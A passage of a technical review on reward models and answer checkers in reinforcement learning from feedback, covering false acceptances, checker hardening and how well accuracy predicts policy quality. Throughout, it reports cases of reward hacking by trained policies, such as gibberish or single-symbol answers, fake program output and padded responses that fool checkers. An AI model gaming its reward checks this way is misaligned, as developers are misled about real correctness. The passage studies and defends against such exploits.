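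The opposing view is that people's choices are often poor evidence of what they want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters who repeated 75 comparisons three days later chose the same response only 68% of the time. If each rater has a settled preference and departs from it at random, this implies that they do so in about 20% of choices. A reward model that predicted the settled preferences perfectly would then match only about 80% of the recorded choices. Random departures mostly average out in training, but a consistent bias towards long or confident answers doesn't, and a policy will amplify it. A patient who prefers a long, reassuring answer would presumably change their mind on learning that it left out a serious risk. On this view, a reward model should predict the choice people would make with enough time and information, so it can improve even as its measured accuracy falls.

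On both views, a reward model is at fault if it favours a cue more than people do. The ordinary model in the ODIN experiment did so, choosing the longer response in 78% of pairs when raters chose it in 66%. Bharadwaj and colleagues propose that a reward model should favour a cue about as often as people do when the content is the same. Their own remedy is cruder, because it always labels the response with the exaggerated cue as rejected, even when the cue is a list format, which people like. It still reduced disagreement with people on their test pairs from 39.4% to 32.5% and left overall RewardBench accuracy about the same.

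The two views conflict only where raters are consistently wrong, and a developer needs an independent check, such as the clinical rubric, to know when they are. Without one, the developer can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether the reward model has lost a bias or a real preference. Separate accuracy figures, like those for ODIN, at least show whether the model agrees less with raters on pairs where they chose the response with the cue or on pairs where they rejected it.

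## Answer checkers, where the truth is known

When a hardened reward model agrees with people less often, it is hard to say whether the model or the people are wrong. Tasks with a correct answer, such as mathematics, avoid this problem. For these tasks, developers often replace the reward model with an answer checker, which compares a response with a known solution or runs a program against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call the checker a verifier and the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They can count a checker's errors without allowing for raters' tastes. Checkers are only partly comparable to ordinary reward models, because a checker usually has a reference answer, which an ordinary reward model lacks.

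### False acceptances and false rejections

A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the checker rewards, and a false rejection is a correct answer that it doesn't. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-acceptance rate as the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the false-rejection rate as the share of correct answers that it rejects. Two checkers can have the same accuracy and very different errors, as in this example with 500 correct and 500 wrong answers:

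| Checker | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 | 100 | 0 | 500 | 90% |
| Lenient | 500 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 90% |

With the strict checker, a policy can earn reward only by answering correctly. It may learn to write its answers in a format that the checker recognizes, which does little harm. The lenient checker also rewards some wrong answers. If the 100 wrong answers it accepts share a feature that the policy can reproduce, such as an opening phrase, the policy can earn full reward without solving any problems.

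Without such a feature, the two checkers are about equally good for training. Suppose that errors occur at random, with a false-acceptance rate a and a false-rejection rate b. A wrong answer then earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b, so a correct answer has an advantage of

1 − a − b

This advantage is 0.8 for both checkers in the table. Many training methods compare responses to the same prompt, so the policy learns from this advantage, and random errors of either kind mostly slow its learning. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

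*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding errors to an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One altered checker rejected every answer in English, so its false-rejection rate began near 100%. A policy trained with it switched to Chinese and kept learning arithmetic. Another checker accepted any response that contained the word "python". The policy trained with that checker learned to write fake program output with arbitrary numbers, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

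They also compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer false acceptances at the start but led to worse policies, probably because the policies learned to guess consistently too high or too low. A checker that makes fewer false acceptances is therefore not necessarily less exploitable.

Real checkers often err mainly in one direction. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a language model that checked answers to olympiad problems rarely rejected a correct one but caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. Public tests for programming tasks caught 82% to 91% of wrong programs.

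### Mathematical checkers on fixed data and in training

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of mathematical checkers on fixed collections of answers, then used the checkers to train policies. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers.

Rule-based checkers use hand-written rules to decide whether two expressions are equal. At least about 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected between 5% and 22% of correct answers, depending on the rules and the dataset. For example, one rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4. They rejected correct answers more often when the answers came from stronger models.

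Huang and colleagues then added a language model as a second checker, for only the answers the rules had rejected. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the second checker accepted. Both are averages over four datasets. The policy score is the average on six mathematics benchmarks at the best point of each run.

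| Second checker | Precision | Recall | Policy score | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 55.0 | No |
| Untrained model, 1.5B | 68% | 49% | 57.3 | No |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 55.6 | Yes |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 90% | 86% | 57.0 | No |
| xVerify, 3B | 90% | 78% | Not reported | No |

Fine-tuning on about 20,000 examples improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model on both measures, but training a policy with it still collapsed. After about 450 steps, the checker's reward rose sharply while the reward according to GPT-4o fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or with long stretches of gibberish. Policies also exploited this checker on a second mathematics dataset and on general science questions. In the science experiment, the policy's score on a test of graduate-level questions fell from 36.4% before training to 35.9%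 after.

The averages don't show that fine-tuning helped on DeepscaleR, the dataset for the main training run, only by making the model reject fewer correct answers. Recall rose from 50% to 58%, while precision went from 70% to 69%. For every 100 correct answers that the rules had rejected, the model accepted 50 before fine-tuning, along with about 21 wrong answers, and 58 afterward, along with about 26 wrong answers.

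Five extra wrong answers can't explain a collapse, and ordinary test data contain few single-symbol answers, so Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of nonsense answer on each checker. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of misleading opening phrases from 21.7% to 35.0% and that of near-empty answers from 23.6% to 29.5%, but lowered that of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%. These rates also don't match what happened in training, where the policy used gibberish to exploit the fine-tuned model and never exploited the original one. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't capable enough to find the original model's weaknesses.

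The prompts also differed. The fine-tuned model saw the original question, while the untrained one saw only the two answers to compare. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that leaving out the question cut the rate at which a 72-billion-parameter model accepted empty or generic answers on one mathematics test from 78.7% to 2.8%. But general-verifier and xVerify saw the question too, and policies didn't exploit them, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

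xVerify was both accurate and hard to exploit. Each of six representative kinds of nonsense answer fooled it at most 1.1% of the time, and throughout training its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward according to GPT-4o. It gives its verdict directly, without first writing out reasoning that a misleading answer could steer. It is also twice as large as the fine-tuned model, so the cause of its resistance is uncertain. The one checker that policies exploited was less accurate than either xVerify or general-verifier. Huang's experiment is therefore evidence that a gain in accuracy can come with a loss of robustness, and not that the most accurate checkers are the easiest to exploit.

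### Rubrics in medicine and science

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a more accurate checker was harder to exploit. They trained policies on medical and science questions, each with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as facts a good answer should mention. The checker decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share met. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, provided the reference judgements.

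The table gives false acceptances and false rejections as shares of all judgements, measured before training. The last two rows give the share of criteria that all three panel members rejected, among those the checker had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier.

| Measure | Subject | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel | Medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
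| | Science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| False acceptances | Medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| | Science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| False rejections | Medicine | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| | Science | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Wrong share of new credits | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| | Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, the share of new credits that were wrong showed no upward trend, though it never came close to zero. The two policies also differed on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

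Before training, GPT-4o-mini's false acceptances were two to four times as common as GPT-OSS-120B's. During training, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits. The two counts use slightly different definitions, but the size of the increase suggests that training pushed the policy toward answers that the weaker checker wrongly accepted.

This result is compatible with Huang's because the better checkers improved in different ways, even though overall accuracy rose in both cases. GPT-OSS-120B made fewer false rejections than GPT-4o-mini and less than half as many false acceptances. Huang's fine-tuning reduced false rejections on the main training dataset but slightly increased false acceptances.

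Better checking also can't fix a bad rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and the policy's answers became longer, with more claims and more false ones.

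### Deliberately lenient checkers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly, whereas the earlier experiments used other language models to stand in for the truth. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a language model explains each decision by naming the features that mattered. Only 124,416 combinations of feature values are possible, so a program can work out which features determined a decision. The true reward is high when the explanation names all the features needed for the decision and few others.

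They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact checker and against several flawed ones. The exact checker scored every response in all of these runs. The model's true reward started at 0.731. Selection error is the chance that a checker ranks the worse of two explanations higher. Two figures in the last column come from runs with different random seeds.

| Checker | Scores on average | Selection error | True reward after training |
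|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Correct | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Requires only that the named features suffice | Too high | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Requires only that no needed feature is missing | Too high | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Lacks one access rule | Too low | 2–4% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | Too low | 4.3% | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | Too low | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
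| Misreads 30% of features at random | Too low | 30.8% | 0.641 |

The two lenient checkers don't penalize unnecessary features, so the policy learned to add them. In one run with the first, the average number of named features rose from 6.0 to 7.5. The checker's score on new cases reached about 0.94, while the true reward fell below its starting value.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend that developers err on the strict side when they have to choose. They calculate that lenient errors do 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones for the same amount of selection error, counting only the training steps that gave the policy something to learn from. The case is weaker without that adjustment, because the second lenient checker and the one that misread 15% of features had similar selection errors and led to policies of similar quality. The strict errors were at least easier to notice. By the end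 of one run with the checker that misread 15% of features, the measured reward was only about 0.5, while the true reward was 0.678.

In ten further runs with other models and training set-ups, the first lenient checker always lowered the true reward relative to the exact one, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

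Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived the condition under which training with a flawed checker makes a policy worse. Let p be the share of responses that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of all responses that are correct is

p(1 − q)

Training raises p. Correctness falls at the same time whenever

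p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost when a larger share of accepted responses is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained by accepting more responses. For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted responses rises from 20% to 40%, accepted correct answers fall from 40% to 36% of all responses.

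Exploitation can reinforce itself, because accepted wrong answers influence each update in proportion to their share of all accepted answers. In one set of simulations, correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When that share started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when it started at 50%, correctness fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment made exploitation easy because the model's initial training had already included examples of the exploit.

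A developer can't detect this failure from the checker's verdicts alone. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Some outside information about correctness is necessary, but it doesn't have to cover every response. When they audited a random quarter of accepted responses and used the results to adjust the updates, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

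### First sentences as adversarial examples

Zhao and colleagues made a checker harder to fool by adding adversarial examples to its training data, much as Bukharin and colleagues did with a preference model. After seeing a training run collapse into replies such as "Solution" and "Thought process:", which the checker accepted as correct, they tested ten such empty replies on a range of language models. GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B, the checker in the collapsed run, accepted them 66.8% of the time.

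To make the adversarial examples, they took 20,000 questions from an existing training set of 160,000 examples and had a language model start solving each one. They kept only the first sentence of each response, which usually contains a plan but no answer, and labelled it as incorrect. The table compares three checkers based on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

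| Measure | No fine-tuning | 160,000 original examples | With 20,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptances of empty replies, average | 12.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| False acceptances of empty replies, worst case | 31.0% | 11.5% | 2.9% |
| Kappa with GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Kappa with people | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench | 89.1% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard | 80.2% | 82.5% | 84.4% |

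The added examples greatly reduced false acceptances without clearly reducing accuracy. Agreement with GPT-4o stayed the same. Agreement with people fell slightly, but this was measured on only 500 responses. Accuracy fell by about half a point on one benchmark and rose by about two points on the harder one. A reply that is only an opening sentence, with no answer, never deserves a reward, so the checker could learn to reject such replies without becoming stricter about complete answers.

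Most of the protection came from the original examples, which also made the checker more accurate. So fine-tuning doesn't always make a checker easier to exploit, even though it seemed to in Huang's experiment.

Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy against the hardened checker, so their results don't show whether one would find new exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar experiment that included policy training. Fine-tuning a checker on tokens that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without hardening. A new search still found tokens that fooled the hardened checkers 9% to 31% of the time.

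### When stricter checking costs false rejections

Raising the score that a checker requires to accept an answer makes it stricter, but always risks rejecting more correct answers. Suppose a checker's scores for correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread and averages two standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the averages accepts 16% of wrong answers and rejects 16% of correct ones. Raising the threshold until only 1% of wrong answers pass increases false rejections to 63%. Reaching 1% without more false rejections would require a better checker, with averages 3.3 standard deviations apart. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

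Additional tests can also reject correct answers if the tests are faulty. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of programming tasks in which language models wrote new tests to catch faulty programs that had passed the original tests. About 62% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

False rejections also make policies worse, though usually by less than exploitation does. In another study from the same review, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and fixing such errors during training raised the policy's final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Using Huang's rule-based checker alone similarly led to a score 2.3 points lower than combining it with the untrained model, and longer training didn't close the gap. False rejections can also cluster on difficult problems. One checker rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those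 to the easiest, so it withheld rewards where the policy probably had the most to learn.

Stricter checking may bring little benefit if the policy isn't exploiting the false acceptances. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies with programming tests that passed some wrong solutions. According to Gupta and Joshi, the rewards for wrong code didn't grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems was unaffected. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that its experiments don't establish that false acceptances are inherently more harmful than false rejections.

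The accuracy lost to stricter checking thus depends on which responses the checker newly rejects. Rejecting single symbols and bare opening phrases loses almost no accuracy, because no correct answer looks like them. If the checker can't distinguish an exploit from a correct answer, it can't reject the exploit without also rejecting the correct answer, as in Tsipras's theorem for image classifiers. A developer then has to give the checker more information, for example through audits, or tolerate more false rejections.

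## Whether accuracy on a fixed test set predicts the quality of the policy

Most experiments on hardening report how much it lowers preference accuracy. This loss matters to a developer only if it makes the final policy worse. When reward models differ widely in accuracy, the more accurate ones usually lead to better policies. But most hardening methods change accuracy by only a percentage point or two, and differences that small predict policy quality poorly.

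### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) measured how closely a policy's quality follows the accuracy of its reward model. Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model on about 105,000 preference pairs, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. Accuracy was the share of RewardBench pairs that a reward model ordered the same way as the gold model.

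They optimized against every reward model using best-of-1,280 sampling and, separately, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. To put the results on one scale, they divided the gain in gold reward by the gain from optimizing against the gold model itself. A value of 1 means the imperfect model produced as large a gain as the gold model, and a negative value means the policy became worse than the starting model.

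The correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues' values of Kendall's τ imply that the more accurate of two reward models led to the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with reinforcement learning. They call the relationship weak, which understates it. But they also found that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies, which matters more for hardening.

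Accuracy predicts policy quality less well when the reward models have similar accuracies. Suppose a group of reward models has a fifth of the original spread in accuracy, while policy quality follows the same line with the same scatter. The correlation of 0.75 then falls to 0.22, and the more accurate of two models leads to the better policy only about 57% of the time. When Wen and colleagues trained reward models on different amounts of the same data, accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well than it did for models of different sizes. They suggest this was because the reward models were too similar in accuracy.

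How well accuracy predicted policy quality also depended on the choice of test pairs. Pairs of a very good response and a middling one worked best for reinforcement learning, while pairs of a middling response and a poor one worked better for best-of-n. A policy under strong optimization produces mostly responses that the gold model rates highly, so the reward model's errors on those responses do the most damage.

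The study has three main limits. Its gold reward was another reward model trained on the same prompts and responses, so it did not measure flaws common to all ten. The estimates are also noisy. With no KL penalty, the rank correlation for reinforcement learning was 0.61 in the main experiment and 0.48 in a later comparison of penalties. Most importantly, the reward models differed in random label noise, which makes a model worse at ranking responses of every kind. Hardening may lower accuracy on some responses and raise it on others, so the trend across noisy models does not show how much policy quality changes when hardening lowers accuracy by a point.

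### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models led to better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the accuracy of the reward models by training them for different numbers of steps, from 2 to 5,730.

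| Quality judged | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the model that evaluated the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

For all three qualities and all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting and that moderately accurate ones give more suitable rewards. Their measurements don't show a common mechanism, because the reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate model for relevance but less variable rewards for factuality.

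The evaluators are the main weakness of this study. They were less than a point more accurate than the best reward models used in training, so they could easily have misjudged which of two good policies was better. Picking the single best result also favours the middle of the range. If ten reward models were equally good and the results differed only by chance, the most accurate one would produce the best result only 10% of the time. The more accurate models had also usually trained for longer, which may have changed the size and spread of their scores as well as their accuracy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset, one policy family and one type of reward model. Their result is a reason to doubt that accuracy alone determines the quality of the policy, but it is weak evidence that developers should aim for moderate accuracy.

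### Reward variance

A later theory explains how a less accurate reward model could train a better policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. They measure these distances by the reward variance,

average of (r(x, y) − average reward for x)²

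where both averages run over the policy's own responses to the prompt x. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses. It is low when the responses that the policy is likely to give all score about the same, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

Low variance slows learning. Policy-gradient methods, the usual algorithms for RLHF, make a response more likely when it scores above the policy's average and less likely when it scores below. If all likely responses score close to the average, the policy hardly moves. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

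(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises this lower limit tenfold.

The following example has three possible responses. Both reward models use the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Response | Probability at the start | True quality | Score, perfectly accurate model | Score, less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Mediocre | 79.9% | 0 | 0.99 | 0.0 |
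| Gibberish | 0.1% | −1 | 0.00 | 0.5 |

The less accurate model ranks gibberish above the mediocre response, so it gets only two of the three pairs right. But its reward variance is 0.16, compared with 0.001 for the perfectly accurate model, which uses almost its whole scale to separate a response that the policy hardly ever gives from the other two.

Take the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable weight for each response. Policy gradient changes each weight at the rate π(y) · (r(y) − average r). With q for true quality, average quality then improves at the rate

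sum over responses of π(y)² · (q(y) − average q) · (r(y) − average r)

At the start of training, this rate is 0.0004 with the perfectly accurate model and about 120 times higher, 0.051, with the less accurate one. A KL penalty makes the difference permanent. With λ = 0.1, the exact solution for the optimized policy gives the good response a probability of 22% under the perfectly accurate model and more than 99.9% under the less accurate one.

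Razin and colleagues prove that this contrast can be arbitrarily large. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which a given improvement takes arbitrarily long. Another reward model orders almost every pair wrongly but produces the improvement quickly, because it scores one good response far above everything else. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate weight for every response, neither of which holds for real language models. It also shows only that such reward models exist, and nobody would deliberately build either one.

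Accuracy still matters in this theory. Razin and colleagues note that more accurate reward models are usually less open to exploitation, and that their theorem describes early training, before exploitation sets in. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so in the example the good response's lead of 0.01 is as useful as a lead of 1. A perfect benchmark score does not guarantee optimality, because the proof requires the reward model to correctly order the responses that best-of-n samples.

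### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs containing the starting policy's own responses and pairs from UltraFeedback. They built a sixth reward model by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. They put all scores on a common scale.

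| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the imperfect models worked better than the gold reward. With longer training, the gold reward of policies trained on imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

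After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations are based on only about half a dozen reward models, and the squeezed model, which was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, lowers the correlation with accuracy. Razin and colleagues caution that the relationship depends on which reward models one compares.

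The five trained models are better evidence about hardening. The one with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback responses had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses. A developer who chose by UltraFeedback accuracy would have picked the kind of model that, according to Razin and colleagues, trains policies poorly and tends to cause exploitation.

Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from building the test set from the starting policy's responses. Compared with the original RewardBench responses, these gave a lower rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality for best-of-n (0.64 against 0.75) and a slightly higher one for reinforcement learning (0.65 against 0.61). The results probably differ because of how the reward models were made. Wen's differed in label noise, which lowers accuracy on all kinds of responses together, so almost any test set will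 rank them similarly. Razin's were trained on different kinds of responses, so the choice of test set changed their order. Hardening with added or altered responses also changes what a reward model is trained on, so it is closer to Razin's case.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9 to train several policies, and found that the best reward model depended on the policy. The lowest-scoring model had the highest reward variance and produced the largest increase in its own reward, but not in gold reward, because its accuracy was low.

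This matters for any hardening method that brings scores closer together. For example, a penalty for scoring paraphrases differently could also narrow the gaps between the scores of a policy's usual responses. The policy would then learn more slowly, which could partly explain a longer period before quality falls. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not easily fix this, because it also multiplies the noise in the estimated gradient. It did not change the pattern in Razin and colleagues' preliminary tests.

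### Why a fixed test set can't identify the outcome

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove a more general limit, for repairs that remove a single bias from a reward model. They classify a repair by comparing the policies before and after it:

- In a successful removal, true quality rises and the policy's other biases stay the same.
- In bias substitution, another bias in the policy's responses changes and true quality fails to rise.
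- In overcorrection, the other biases stay the same and true quality falls.

An outcome is a contaminated success if quality rises but another bias also changes. They prove that no score computed on a fixed test distribution can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the tester knows the true quality of every test response.

The proof uses one reward model, one repair and one test distribution with four starting policies. Each response has a length, a level of confidence and a quality. The reward model adds these three numbers, and the repair removes length from the sum. Neither the test responses nor their scores depend on the starting policy, so every test result is the same in all four cases.

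The policies differ in how length goes together with confidence and quality in their own responses. If these features are normally distributed, the exact solution for the optimized policy shows that the repair changes the policy's averages by

change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence)/λ

change in quality = −(correlation of length and quality)/λ

A reward for length also rewards whatever else tends to occur with length in that policy's responses. Removing it helps if the policy's longer responses tend to be worse, and hurts if they tend to be better. The table gives the four cases for λ = 1.

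| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful removal |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the row for bias substitution, confidence goes down, so the policy hasn't exchanged one bias for another, but Lamparth and colleagues' definition counts a change in either direction. The theorem holds either way, because a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence would make confidence rise by 0.5 with the same test results.

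The theorem applies to both ordinary preference accuracy and style-controlled benchmarks such as RM-Bench, because both use fixed pairs. Adding more pairs or categories doesn't help. But the theorem shows only that accuracy can't guarantee the quality of the policy. Accuracy can still be useful evidence on average, as Wen and colleagues' correlations show. The proof also assumes that the test distribution differs from the distribution of the starting policy's responses. If the test set consists of those responses and λ is known, a developer can weight each one by e^(r/λ) to estimate what the optimized policy will do. This estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy favors responses that the starting policy rarely gave, and exploits tend to be among those responses.

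Lamparth and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for distinguishing the outcomes. The tester has to compare the policy optimized against the original reward model with the one optimized against the repaired model, and measure the change in true quality and in every bias that the repair didn't target. The proof is almost immediate, because these quantities define the outcomes. The condition is harder to meet, because it requires a measure of true quality and a complete list of biases. A test with an incomplete list can only rule out substitution among the biases on it.

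### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from reward models or from preference training, including ODIN and RRM. None reported enough to show that the removal had succeeded.

- For five works, there was evidence that true quality fell in at least one setting. In two of these cases, the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests.
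- Twelve reported better policies but didn't measure the full range of other biases. RRM's authors, for example, tracked only length.
- Thirteen didn't isolate or measure the effect on policy quality.

Earlier researchers could hardly have designed their studies to meet this standard, because Lamparth and colleagues introduced it. A reader can't rule out a hidden drawback in any of the 30 methods, even the twelve with better policies, but that doesn't mean the methods failed.

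One test shows that a correction for length bias can succeed on the test data and fail in use. A published method estimates the average score for responses of each length and subtracts it. On prompts from AlpacaEval, it reduced the average correlation between score and length in five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Those correlations, like ODIN's loss, pool responses to different prompts. Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Two models now favoured short responses more strongly than they had favoured long ones, and a third that already favoured short responses did so more than before. With best-of-64, two corrected models chose better responses than the originals, two chose worse ones, and the fifth showed no clear difference. The differences were small, with win rates between 48.2% and 51.2%. On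 school mathematics problems, one corrected model's choices were correct 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5% before the correction.

Lamparth and colleagues report that, in the original paper on this method, the same kind of repair raised RewardBench scores by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models. Accuracy can therefore rise while selection gets worse for some reward models and tasks.

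### A length penalty that led to overconfidence

To look for bias substitution in reinforcement learning, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with a penalty on length:

reward = reward-model score − penalty · (number of tokens)/100

The experiment used penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each and 600 training steps per policy. The policies then answered 1,000 open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA and stated their confidence in each answer. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, was used to check general ability.

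| Measure | Starting model | Penalty 0 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With a penalty of 8, the policy was right on 41% of the questions, but its average stated confidence was 84%. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. The penalty would have looked successful to a developer who checked only response length and MMLU.

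The size of the damage is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%, compared with 53% to 58% without a penalty. At a penalty of 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were not clearly significant, which Lamparth and colleagues attribute to using only four seeds.

The experiment is also an extreme case of removing a bias. Ordinary training had made responses only 12 tokens longer than the starting model's. The penalty of 4 was enough to undo this, and the penalty of 8 pushed responses 22 tokens below the starting length. The clear harm appeared only when the penalty did more than cancel the added length, so "overcorrection" may describe it better than "substitution". Accuracy also fell much more (15 points) than stated confidence rose (four points).

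Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models tend to favor confident answers and that a length penalty removes the hedging that would have made those answers less confident. They did not test whether the policy's reward came to depend more on confidence or whether refusals increased. They found no significant change in how often a policy abandoned its answer when the user questioned it, so the penalty didn't affect every bias they measured. The result comes from one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

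### What a lost or unchanged point of accuracy is worth

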